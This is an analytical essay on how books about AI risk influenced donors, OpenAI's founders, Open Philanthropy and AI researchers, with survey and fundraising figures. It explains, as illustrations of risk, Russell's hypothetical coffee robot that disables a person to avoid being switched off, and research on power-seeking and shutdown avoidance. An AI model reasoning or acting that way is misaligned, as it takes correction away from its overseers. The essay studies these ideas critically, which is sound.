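Free copies remove the price, but price rarely stops powerful people from reading a book. Another commenter suggested looking for ways to hand out copies in person in Washington, and mentioned a think tank there that had recently sent its new book to all 535 congressional offices. Someone else replied that this tactic was common and that many of the copies end up in charity shops. This person had one at home with the covering letter to a congressman still inside. Delivery to every office may be worthwhile if a few people read the book, but the number of copies delivered doesn't measure readership.

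Giving copies to people who ask for them avoids much of this waste. *Giving away copies of Uncontrollable by Darren McKee* describes how one enthusiast offered to pay for strangers' copies and later arranged for a service called Impact Books to send them. MIRI offered to support reading groups, possibly with free books. Yudkowsky and Soares gave away 1,000 e-books to mark their book's first anniversary, as they announced in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. But people who ask for a book on AI risk are usually interested in it already, and few of them will be influential people such as senators.

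A single reader can matter more than any of these totals. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* (autumn 2026) that the book had directly persuaded Congressman Greg Casar that AI is an existential risk, but he doesn't explain how the book reached Casar.

### Oxford's figures for *Superintelligence*

The most quoted figures for Bostrom's book come from the University of Oxford's submission to the 2021 Research Excellence Framework, the UK's assessment of university research. Departments submit case studies of how their research has affected the world outside universities, and panels grade them. The case studies counted for a quarter of each department's grade in 2021, and the grades help decide how much public funding a university receives, so Oxford had a strong incentive to describe the effects of its research as large.

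Oxford's case study *AI: Alignment, Policy and Governance* claims that *Superintelligence* sold over 250,000 copies, appeared in 31 languages and reached over 7 million people. The sales figure is plausible. The book's publisher, Oxford University Press, is a department of the university, so the university could look up the real number, but the case study doesn't list any sales records among its supporting evidence.

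The figure of 7 million for the book's reach is much weaker. It appears to count views of Bostrom's 2015 TED talk, which by October 2020 had over 4.8 million views on TED's site and over 2.2 million on YouTube. Together, that is about 28 views for every copy of the book sold. Some people will have watched the talk twice, and many will never have opened the book.

Oxford also mentions dozens of people who said publicly that the book had changed how they saw the risk from AI. The number is small and Oxford chose which comments to quote, but they are better evidence of changed minds than 7 million views. The case study also covers the work of seven other researchers, and it attributes the effects to the book and their work together.

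| | *Superintelligence* | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
|---|---|---|
| Copies sold | Over 250,000 by the end of 2020 | No total in MIRI's reports |
| Languages besides English | About 30 | 3 by March 2026, with at least 5 more planned |
| Claimed audience | Over 7 million people | Millions of views |
| What the audience figure counts | Views of one talk | Views of many interviews and appearances |
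| Who reports it | The author's university | The authors' employer |

*Superintelligence* sold an average of roughly 750 copies a week worldwide over about six and a half years. That rate would be far too low for the weekly bestseller lists of 2025, though the total is large for a demanding book from a university press. The book appeared on the *New York Times* list in 2014, but most of its readers may well have come to it later.

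### What MIRI planned to do differently

At the end of 2025, MIRI said it would spend less of the next year producing new material. It planned to use its existing material to support people who were raising the alarm with their own audiences, and to spend more time responding to the news. An early example of this approach is a video about the book's disaster scenario by 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. By March 2026 MIRI's communications team had grown from five people to thirteen, and MIRI later started AI StopWatch, which it describes as a channel for AI news and analysis.

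MIRI relies on other people's audiences because it has the impression that listeners are more receptive when they hear about the problem through channels they already trust. This is plausible and fits the range of programmes on which the authors appeared, but MIRI had not compared how listeners respond to the same argument from a trusted presenter and from Yudkowsky. A presenter who retells the argument may also drop the steps that the authors consider most important.

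MIRI also wanted to hire someone to measure which arguments and kinds of communication work. During the launch, it had relied heavily on what staff noticed in conversations with strangers, friends and policymakers, who may be more polite to someone from MIRI than in an anonymous survey. In a discussion under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, MIRI admitted that its 2026 plans differed so much from its earlier work that the past offered little guidance about whether they would succeed.

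## Effects on founders, investors and donors

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Bill Gates all praised *Superintelligence* in public within nine months of its publication, and by the end of 2015 Musk and Altman had helped to found OpenAI. The evidence that the book influenced what these readers did is much stronger in some cases than in others.

| Date | What happened | Connection to the book |
|---|---|---|
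| June 2014 | Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy writes that he hopes to make AI risk a priority | Before publication |
| July 2014 | *Superintelligence* comes out in Britain | |
| August 2014 | Musk recommends it on Twitter | He names the book |
| January 2015 | AI researchers meet in Puerto Rico, and Musk gives $10 million for safety research | Timing only; Musk credits the researchers |
| Early 2015 | Altman publishes two posts on machine intelligence | He praises the book but doesn't say it changed his mind |
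| March 2015 | Gates recommends the book | He names it but mentions no decision |
| May 2015 | Altman suggests an AI project to Musk | Timing only; Altman's stated worry is Google |
| August 2015 | Open Philanthropy publishes a report on AI risk | It recommends the book, with reservations |
| December 2015 | Altman, Musk and others announce OpenAI | Timing only; Musk later credits a quarrel |
| September 2016 | Karnofsky explains why he changed his mind | He credits the book and the reaction to it |

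### From a tweet to a laboratory

On the first weekend of August 2014, Musk told his Twitter followers that the book was worth reading and that people needed to be "super careful" with AI. *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (Newcomb, 2014) reported that he made these comments after reading it. Musk had told CNBC in June that AI could turn out badly, and that he had invested in the AI company DeepMind partly to keep an eye on the technology. Unless he had seen a draft by then, he was already worried about AI before he read the book, and it gave him a better argument for that worry.

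The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that Max Tegmark had co-founded, organized the Puerto Rico meeting. Later that month, Musk gave FLI the $10 million to pass on to researchers. In the announcement, he said that leading AI researchers were calling safety important and that he agreed. The book may have helped make such a meeting possible, but Musk didn't mention it when he publicly explained the gift.

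Altman was running Y Combinator (YC), which funds start-ups, at the time. In *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015), he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and that Bostrom's book was the best thing he had seen on the subject. His argument, which is close to instrumental convergence, is that a machine might wipe people out while pursuing an unrelated goal, much as people wash bacteria off their hands without wishing them harm.

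But Altman didn't say he had learned this from Bostrom. He credited his time as a student in Stanford's AI lab for a related point, that programs often meet their targets in ways nobody predicted. At the end of *Machine intelligence, part 2* (2015), he thanked seven people for reading drafts, including Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, who was then running MIRI. He thanked the researcher Dario Amodei in particular. He could easily have picked up the same ideas from any of them.

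Gates's endorsement is weaker evidence that the book influenced him. He told Robin Li, the head of the Chinese company Baidu, that he would "highly recommend" it, but he had already said in January that he was concerned about superintelligence. He may have read the book before then, so the dates don't show whether it caused his concern.

The founding of OpenAI is better documented because of a lawsuit. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces an email of 25 May 2015 in which Altman told Musk that almost definitely no one could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He asked whether YC should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology on behalf of the world. In another message, listed among the court exhibits in The Tech Emails Files, he described the mission as creating the first general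 AI and using it to empower individuals.

Musk, who had sued OpenAI for betraying its nonprofit mission, told a court in April 2026 why it was founded. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes him as saying that "the reason OpenAI exists" is that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, once called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life. He used *The Terminator* to describe a bad future and *Star Trek* to describe a good one. He also complained that Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI at that time (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

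Musk was testifying about events eleven years earlier, and his case depended on his having had unselfish motives. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he argued AI would be safe only if kept from people trying to make money from it, then acknowledged that his own AI company, xAI, was for-profit. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed his claims, but the verdict doesn't establish which conversation led to OpenAI's founding. The quarrel with Page can't have started Musk's fear of AI, since he dated the quarrel to 2015 and had been warning people about AI the year before.

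Both men say they acted because Google was ahead in AI. The book may well have helped convince them that such a lead was worth worrying about, which would make it one cause among several.

### Open Philanthropy's change of mind

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, is the best documented case. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, helped to set it up, and Karnofsky led it. In September 2016 Karnofsky published a short essay, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, and a much longer account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He describes what he believed before the book, what changed and what he did afterwards. Very few other people who praised the book have done this.

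Karnofsky first came across the arguments in 2007, through people who supported MIRI. He accepted that a powerful AI wouldn't automatically share human values, but it put him off that hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed MIRI's case. He assumed that the experts had strong counterarguments that they weren't bothering to state.

He guessed that the missing counterargument was most likely the difference between a tool and an agent. A tool works out an answer and leaves people to act on it, while an agent acts by itself. He thought much of the danger might never arise if engineers could build very capable tools. He published this objection in 2012, along with several complaints about how MIRI was run.

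Karnofsky skimmed *Superintelligence* before its release and thought its message was much the same as MIRI's, but stated more clearly and carefully. He writes that he would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it. Instead it received a great deal of praise, and Stuart Russell agreed that there was a "value alignment problem". Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing, and he saw no AI researcher use his distinction between tools and agents. Friends in the field gave him the impression that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues.

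He calls the publication of the book and the general reaction to it his "most dramatic update" on whether experts had good reasons for their lack of interest. He had already heard and doubted the book's arguments, so they can't account for most of that update. The book got experts to respond, which gave him evidence about their reasons that he couldn't get from their silence.

A calculation with invented figures shows how this can change a mind. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 40% chance that experts have strong counterarguments they haven't published, and an 80% chance that a famous book would provoke them into publishing any they have. If none appear, the chance that strong counterarguments exist falls to

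(0.4 × 0.2) ÷ (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6) ≈ 12%.

The donor hasn't had to find any argument in the book persuasive, but the result depends on whether the donor can recognise a strong counterargument. Researchers published criticisms, and Karnofsky had to decide for himself that they were weak.

#### What else moved him

Karnofsky's view had begun to shift before the book came out. He moved to San Francisco in 2013 and began meeting people who worked in AI. He sensed that their colleagues mostly took no interest in MIRI's questions, or feared looking unserious, without having concrete reasons to dismiss the risk. Open Philanthropy started a brief investigation in January 2014. In June he wrote that the lack of activity probably wasn't justified and that, if it wasn't, he hoped to make the cause a priority. Because he wrote this a month before the book's publication, it is better evidence of his earlier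 view than his recollections in 2016.

He calls the Puerto Rico meeting another major update. Reports from it persuaded him that the strong hidden counterarguments did not exist, though he thought the open letter that followed was worded too broadly to be a clear endorsement of Bostrom's arguments. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a piece for people who follow philanthropy, credits FLI with partly winning him over.

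Progress in AI also weakened his objection about tools. In reinforcement learning, engineers train a system by rewarding what it does, and he came to think this might make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool. He had also expected that people would be able to see how a system reaches its answers, but deep learning made that look much harder. He also came to think more highly of MIRI, which had improved its operations, and of effective altruism, the movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good.

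Bostrom also influenced Open Philanthropy in other ways. Its staff interviewed him in May 2015 on topics including the risks and benefits of faster progress (Open Philanthropy, 2015). One of Karnofsky's housemates, Nick Beckstead, had worked at Bostrom's institute. Karnofsky thinks his changing social circle was a relatively minor factor.

#### From belief to grants

Open Philanthropy's August 2015 report, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, recommends *Superintelligence* to readers who want to learn about the subject, but adds that the organisation doesn't endorse all of the book's arguments. For a shorter introduction, it suggests two blog posts by Tim Urban that largely summarise the book. The report repeats the paperclip story and another of Bostrom's examples, in which a machine turns the solar system into computing hardware to settle a famous mathematical problem,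 and calls these specific scenarios unlikely. The staff also drew on conversations with MIRI from 2011 onwards and one with Russell in February 2014.

Some of the report's reasoning is questionable. The staff weren't sure how many signatories of FLI's open letter actually worried about losing control of AI. They argued that the signatures were a reason for concern either way, because anyone who signed without sharing the worry had evidently not thought much about it. This argument is sound only if a different response, such as many well-informed people refusing to sign, would have made the staff less concerned.

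The attention could also have deterred Open Philanthropy, which looks for causes that other donors neglect. Karnofsky wondered whether the book's reception and Musk's gift had convinced so many people that Open Philanthropy's money was no longer needed. In 2015 Open Philanthropy investigated FLI's call for research proposals, which its grant page describes as the first formal call in the field. It decided to help fund the call and commissioned a survey of the field. Karnofsky also came to expect powerful AI sooner. By 2016, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity*, he considered the cause highly neglected despite the recent publicity.

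Oxford's submission to the research assessment counts $114,813,767 that Open Philanthropy had committed to AI risk since 2015. Karnofsky's essays are good evidence that the book contributed to this, and he says his change of mind was a major factor in Open Philanthropy taking up the work. But given what he had written in June 2014, Open Philanthropy might well have taken up the cause later without the book. The commitments averaged about $19 million a year over six years. If the book brought the decision forward by one year, its contribution would be closer to $19 million than to $115 million, though somewhat higher if grants were growing.

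Oxford also cites an Open Philanthropy officer who, in 2020, called Bostrom's work on "astronomical waste" an important factor in the organisation's early interest in the long-run future. That work argues from the enormous number of future lives at stake. Karnofsky uses the same essay as an example of what had put him off, which was drawing a very unusual conclusion from simple logic without much investigation. Both accounts can be true, because an argument can interest people without convincing them, and people at one organisation can react differently. But the contrast shows how much an account of influence can depend on whom the university asks.

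### Did the warnings speed up AI?

Not everyone who takes superintelligence seriously opposes building it. In his second post of 2015, Altman asked for regulation that would slow down "the bad guys" and speed up "the good guys", because so much would depend on the first superhuman machine. He suggested safeguards such as keeping advanced systems on computers with no network connection and requiring human approval for each round of self-improvement. By late May he was asking Musk about building AI before Google did.

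He reasoned that if superintelligence is possible and nobody can prevent it, and the first one could decide humanity's future, then a careful group might do some good by building it first. This turns a warning about the technology into a reason to build it. Bostrom's book supports the premise that the first superintelligence could be decisive, but Bostrom also warned that developers in a race would skip precautions, which is a reason not to add another competitor.

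OpenAI's founders said they would deal with the danger by sharing the technology. Elektor's *OpenAI* quotes Altman's hope that AI would be freely available to everyone and not belong to "a single entity". Within days, Scott Alexander attacked this plan in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He imagines a cheap nuclear device that blows up half the planet if anyone builds it slightly wrong. The elites, pleased that no country can monopolise the bomb, send instructions to every household. Sharing protects people against a tyrant with a superintelligence, but it does not prevent accidents, and alignment is mostly about preventing accidents.

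OpenAI's founders also planned on a large scale from the start. Fortune (2024) quotes an email in which Musk urged them to announce $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. The nonprofit eventually raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others. In November 2015, Musk suggested that an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it would probably be better, according to emails that OpenAI published during its dispute with him.

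Some of the money for safety went to OpenAI too. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted it $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy wanted to influence how the company handled risk. If the total that Oxford presents as support for AI safety includes this grant, about a quarter of that money went to a company trying to build the technology.

The evidence that *Superintelligence* led to OpenAI is weaker than the evidence about Open Philanthropy. Altman and Musk both praised the book and founded the company within a year and a half, but neither said in the emails and testimony described above that the book led them to do so. Altman has credited Yudkowsky more directly. In a 2023 Twitter post, he wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate work on human-level AI and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. He was partly teasing,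 since Yudkowsky had spent years trying to prevent this outcome. The post came two years before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so any such influence must have come through Yudkowsky's earlier writing and his contacts.

Yudkowsky regards the result as a disaster and has said that nothing else Musk has done could make up for the harm of launching OpenAI. Bostrom was more measured in a 2017 paper on openness in AI development. He thought openness would probably be beneficial in the short term and favoured openness about safety methods, but warned that sharing source code and scientific results could make a later AI race so close that the winner would have no time for precautions. These judgements concern OpenAI and its strategy, and don't show how far either author blames his own writing.

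Altman already gives the usual defence in his email, that AI was going to happen anyway, and it has considerable merit. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, before *Superintelligence* appeared, and deep learning was already producing striking results. Without the book, large companies would almost certainly still have worked on advanced AI.

Other laboratories might have worked more slowly without OpenAI, even if they would still have pursued advanced AI. OpenAI hired leading researchers and later released ChatGPT, which pushed its rivals to release products of their own. The argument that others would have built AI anyway is also awkward for OpenAI's founders, who thought that one more laboratory could affect how AI turned out. If OpenAI could change who built advanced AI first, it could presumably also change when it was built.

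Whether the book is to blame for a faster race depends on how much OpenAI sped up AI development and how likely it is that nobody would have founded OpenAI without the book. Suppose OpenAI brought advanced AI forward by two years, and there is a 10% chance that the book was essential to its founding. The book's expected effect is then 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 years, which would give safety researchers about ten weeks less to work. Nobody knows either number, but even a modest chance that the book contributed could matter if the danger is as great as these authors believe.

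The evidence for the book's benefits is better than the evidence for its harm, because Karnofsky wrote down his reasons in detail and the founders of OpenAI did not. The harm could still be larger, since a few million dollars of extra safety research might not make up for a much faster race.

### A bestseller and a fundraiser in 2025

MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years at the end of 2025, about three months after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached the bestseller list. The target was $6 million, of which donors were to give $4.4 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund would match the first $1.6 million they gave.

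The $1.8 million that MIRI reported raising must exclude the matching money. If it included the full match, donors would have given only about $200,000, far too little to unlock that match. Donors therefore gave about 41% of what MIRI had hoped to get from them, and only about $200,000 more than it needed to secure all the matching money.

Even the matching money is poor evidence that the book persuaded new people to donate. The fund's main backer is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, whom Open Philanthropy's 2015 report describes as a major MIRI donor. He had discussed MIRI with GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Karnofsky co-founded, as early as 2011.

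The result doesn't show that the book failed to persuade donors, because there is no recent fundraiser to compare it with. MIRI had also shifted from technical research to warning people about AI risk since its last public fundraiser, and it didn't know how many earlier supporters would fund the new work. It expected to end the year with $10 million in reserve even without donations, so some donors may have thought other groups needed the money more. That reserve, the donations and the match together could cover about 20 months at its projected budget of $8 million a year, a little short of the two years it wanted.

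MIRI and Bostrom's institute each had a budget of about $1 million in 2015, according to Open Philanthropy, and few donors had considered AI safety seriously. A book that made the subject respectable could bring in a large new source of money. By 2025 the wealthy donors most likely to care had known the arguments for years, and many had already chosen which organisations to support.

MIRI's account of the book's effects mentions a wide range of endorsements, and members of Congress who said the book had been valuable to their thinking, but no investor who made a different decision because of it. Investors as a group evidently kept backing AI companies, since OpenAI's valuation had reached $852 billion by the time of the trial. There may still have been individual exceptions. A fund manager who turned down a deal after reading the book would have little reason to announce it, and might not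 want the company to know why.

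## Effects on researchers

A book can affect AI researchers by making its subject respectable, giving them terms for discussing it, or persuading some of them to work on it. It can have one of these effects without the others. For example, a researcher may use Bostrom's terms without sharing his fears, and a student may change careers because of a book that most of the field considers silly.

### A philosopher and a textbook author

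Bostrom came to AI from philosophy, so researchers could dismiss him as an outsider. They could hardly dismiss Russell that way, since he is a computer scientist at Berkeley. Many of them first learned about AI from *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig.

The reception of Bostrom's book is hard to compare with that of Russell's, because Russell helped Bostrom by writing a blurb for *Superintelligence* that said he made a persuasive case. Russell was also concerned about AI risk before *Superintelligence* came out. The third edition of his textbook, from 2009, cited Yudkowsky and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who had written about the dangers of self-improving machines. In spring 2014, a few months before Bostrom's book was published, Russell and three physicists, including Stephen Hawking, published a warning against complacency about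 such machines.

That November, Russell put his argument into a short online essay, *Of Myths and Moonshine*. The title refers to a 1933 remark by the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who called the idea of getting energy from atoms "moonshine" the day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

Several surveys of authors at leading AI conferences have quoted or summarised this essay and asked for their opinion of it. In the 2016 survey, according to AI Impacts, two thirds called the problem at least moderately important. But *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 63% thought it less valuable to work on than other problems in the field, and only 33% thought it harder. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that in 2023, 57% thought it harder and 54% called it very important or among the most important problems in AI, though respondents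 still didn't generally think it more valuable to work on.

The share of surveyed researchers who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. ChatGPT can't explain most of the rise, because researchers answered the 2022 survey before it came out. *Human Compatible* and the first large language models both appeared between 2016 and 2022, so either could have contributed, but nobody asked the respondents whether they had read a book on AI risk.

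### What the critics said

The best-known objection is a joke by Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu, who said in 2015 that he didn't worry about AI turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. Russell answers in *Human Compatible* that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe, drink or eat there. His comparison fits companies that openly aim to build human-level AI, as OpenAI did from the end of 2015, better than it fits most researchers of the time, who had no such plan.

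Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, thought Bostrom had misjudged what experts believed. While preparing his book, Bostrom had surveyed several groups, including the hundred most cited people in AI. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Bostrom and Müller, 2025) reprints the letter they sent to that group. They wrote that the results would reflect researchers' actual views only if nearly everybody replied, but 29 of the hundred did.

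In 2016 Etzioni ran his own survey of 193 fellows of the main AI association, and 80 replied. None expected superintelligence within ten years, 7.5% expected it in ten to 25 years, 67.5% in more than 25 years, and 25% never. He published the results under a headline saying that the experts didn't see superintelligent AI as a threat. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied that Etzioni had asked only when superintelligence would arrive. Someone who expects it in thirty years may still think it dangerous, and Bostrom had not claimed it was close.

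The roboticist Rodney Brooks also thought the worry was a few hundred years too early. He later objected that a program clever enough to subvert human society would surely understand that it was causing people problems. Russell replied that it might well understand this, but would have no reason to treat people's distress as a problem if its goals left out whatever they were upset about losing.

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued in 2019 that the wish to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence, so machines would lack it unless somebody built it in. Russell replied in a public exchange on Facebook with the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee, a person who might switch it off, and a button that would disable the person. If fetching the coffee earns the robot 100 points and there is a 1% chance that the person intervenes, its expected score is 99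 if it leaves the person alone and 100 if it presses the button, so it presses the button even though it has no survival instinct.

LeCun replied that nobody would be stupid enough to build the coffee robot without safeguards, and that designers would add more as they found problems. His reply works well for machines that people can observe and repair, but not for one capable enough to stop them from doing so. The disagreement was therefore more about whether there will be time to correct mistakes than about the coffee robot.

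These four men gave researchers reasons to ignore the books, but much of the field had other priorities anyway. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) lists an article whose headline tells readers to forget killer robots because bias is the real danger.

### Where the argument stands now

The critics have mostly kept their views. In 2023 Ng accused large technology companies of spreading fears of extinction to win regulation that would hurt their competitors. The same year, LeCun put the chance of such a catastrophe below 1% in a post cited in Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Brooks still publishes a yearly scorecard of his technology predictions, in which he mocks inflated expectations of AI. Etzioni shifted his position slightly in 2020, when he proposed watching for warning signs that human-level AI was approaching, such as cars that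 drive themselves everywhere.

Many less famous researchers also doubt some of the arguments for AI risk. Field surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning, about 9% of whom worked on AI safety. He found that 42% thought human-level AI was too far away to worry about, 37% thought future systems would be tools without goals of their own, and 35% thought people could always switch off a misbehaving system. Even so, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

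The objection that it is too soon to worry about AI risk has weakened the most. In 2016, the median researcher gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reported that this date was 2042 in the latest survey of the series, from December 2024. But the answers depend heavily on the wording of the question. When the same survey asked about automating every occupation, the median date was 2098.

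The 1,580 respondents also gave a median 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, up from 5% a year earlier. Only about a tenth of the researchers contacted replied, and Portfolio notes that the sample probably included too few people from the leading AI companies. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell complained that the previous round had left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

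A question that mentions extinction also prompts people to think about it. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, describes a survey that asked over 4,000 researchers to say in their own words what worried them most about AI. The team concluded that existential threat was not a major concern. The two results are compatible, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 10% when asked and still spend most days worrying about something else. Together, they suggest that the idea has become acceptable but not a priority.

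Researchers can say more in public than they could in 2014. When Evan Hubinger backed Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026, he put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), but he did not credit a book.

### Where the words came from

The field's most successful term, "value alignment", didn't originate in a popular book. Russell popularised it in 2014. Bostrom, writing the same year, used the terms "control problem" and "value loading", the latter meaning getting human values into a machine. *AI loyalty* (2020), a paper on whose interests AI assistants should serve, cites a November 2014 blog post about Russell's call to make the value alignment problem part of AI's mainstream agenda.

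*Human Compatible* then helped bring the term into academic writing. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) quotes a sentence from page 137, in which Russell describes a failure of alignment as giving machines objectives that don't quite match our own. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats the term as a standard name for making AI act on human intentions or values, and applies it well beyond superintelligence.

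In 2008 Omohundro described "basic AI drives", much the same idea as instrumental convergence. Bostrom gave the idea its present name in a 2012 article, and his book *Superintelligence* popularized it. In 2021 Alex Turner and colleagues formalized it mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, which credits the hypothesis to Omohundro, Bostrom and Russell. They proved that in certain simplified environments, most possible goals make it best for an agent to keep its options open, which usually means not being switched off.

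| Term | Earlier source | What the books added | Unfamiliar to this share of Field's respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Russell's "value alignment" (2014) | Russell and Christian brought it to general readers | 33% |
| Instrumental convergence | Omohundro's "basic AI drives" (2008); Bostrom's article (2012) | *Superintelligence* made the name well known | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition, the idea that AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | Yudkowsky (2004) | *Superintelligence* explained it at length | 77% |

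"Unfamiliar" here means that respondents had never heard of a term or had only heard of it. More than ten years after *Superintelligence* widely publicized it, instrumental convergence was still a specialist term. But ideas can spread without their names, since 51% of the same respondents agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control.

Field suggests that some researchers are sceptical because they don't know the literature. People familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in that opinion. The correlation could also arise because people who already worry about AI have more reason to learn the terms.

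### Who joined, and what they had read

Turner is also the clearest example of recruitment. He read Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story in 2016, then *Superintelligence* in 2017 while doing a PhD on an unrelated AI topic. Bostrom's book convinced him that AI safety was a serious problem. He taught himself the relevant mathematics, changed his supervisor and research topic, and later joined Google DeepMind. Because his account gives dates, it is much stronger evidence than a blurb. Although the book drew him into the field, he has since criticised several standard arguments for AI catastrophe.

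Eleven AI safety researchers described their careers for a project on how to enter the field. Three of them named Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as particularly influential, and three named the writings of 80,000 Hours. Stephen Casper moved from biology to machine learning after reading Bostrom. Scott Emmons had a general interest in research, which the book and 80,000 Hours directed towards AI safety. Ondrej Bajgar started with a blog post by Tim Urban, whose writing on AI largely summarises Bostrom, so a count of people who name the book would miss Bajgar. Ethan Perez, now at Anthropic, became more interested in safety through a technical paper on having AI systems debate each other.

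Three out of eleven is 27%, but even if the eleven had been chosen at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 61%. They weren't chosen at random, and all of them knew effective altruism or the online community around Yudkowsky's writing, where people routinely recommend these books. Some readers may have decided to take the subject seriously before they read the book.

It is also hard to separate the effect of Russell's book from that of his other work. In 2016, three years before *Human Compatible*, he founded a research centre at Berkeley, where Turner and Casper both did internships. The centre gave students supervisors, colleagues and something to put on a CV.

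Larger surveys can be more skewed if most of their respondents come through one channel. In a comment under *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights*, an organiser of one survey estimated that half of its respondents came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. If that survey had asked what first drew people to the field, the results would probably have greatly overstated the importance of videos.

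Surveying only people who joined the field creates a further bias, which a larger sample can't remove. Suppose 10,000 students read a book, and 30 of them go into AI safety and believe the book was the reason. If the field has 100 people, a survey would show 30% of recruits attributing their decision to the book, although those recruits are only 0.3% of its readers. If 20 of the 30 would have joined anyway, the book added only ten people. If it also put off 50 students who would otherwise have joined, it shrank the field overall, but the survey would still show 30%.

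Free-book programmes could avoid this. An organisation such as Impact Books, which posted the free copies of *Uncontrollable*, could draw lots when more students ask for a book than it can afford to supply. A year or two later, it could ask both winners and losers what they were working on.

### Would a short essay work better?

*What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* describes a pilot study by Vael Gates, a social scientist, and Collin Burns, a machine-learning researcher, of what researchers think of introductory materials on AI safety. Gates and Burns chose authors at random from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2021. About 28 people went through the same eight essays and talks in a set order and scored each from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

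| Overall rank | Essay or talk | Author |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *More Is Different for AI* | Jacob Steinhardt, machine-learning researcher |
| 2 | *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI* | Vael Gates |
| 3 | *Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns* | Sam Bowman, language-technology researcher |
| 4 | *Frequent arguments about alignment* | John Schulman, co-founder of OpenAI |
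| 5 | *Of Myths and Moonshine* | Stuart Russell |
| 6 | *Current work in AI Alignment* | Paul Christiano, alignment researcher |
| 7 | *Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* | Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy |
| 8 | *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* | Joe Carlsmith, philosopher |

Gates concluded that researchers preferred technical material by and for people in their own field. In their comments, they objected to philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear, and wanted empirical evidence. Those objections would apply to much of *Superintelligence*, although the study included no books.

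The exact ranking is unreliable. Steinhardt's average score for being liked was 5.7 and Gates's was 5.4. One reader calculated that a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 29% of the time if researchers liked the two equally. That calculation treats the scores as coming from separate groups, so a test comparing each researcher's two scores might be more sensitive. Gates and Bowman were close overall, as were Schulman and Russell, but the gap between the top and bottom of the ranking is more convincing.

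The most important criticism is that people can like a text without changing their minds. Several commenters under *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* pointed out that Steinhardt hardly mentions alignment and makes no explicit claim about existential risk, while Carlsmith, who argues for that risk directly, came last. Researchers may therefore have been rejecting the conclusion rather than the style. They also saw the authors' names, so some of the preference for technical texts may have reflected respect for well-known colleagues. One commenter suggested testing this by swapping the names, but Gates doubted there would be the time and money.

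Field asked people for their opinions before and after they read. He randomly gave each participant one of four short texts, including an excerpt from Russell's essay and an ordinary news article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Readers found Russell's the most convincing, but no text produced a statistically significant change in their views. Only 87 people reached the final questions, about 22 per text, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

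Average ratings are a poor measure of recruitment, which depends on a few unusual readers. If 27 of 28 researchers dislike a long philosophical book and the other one changes career because of it, the book has recruited more people than an essay that all 28 enjoy but that leads none of them to change career.

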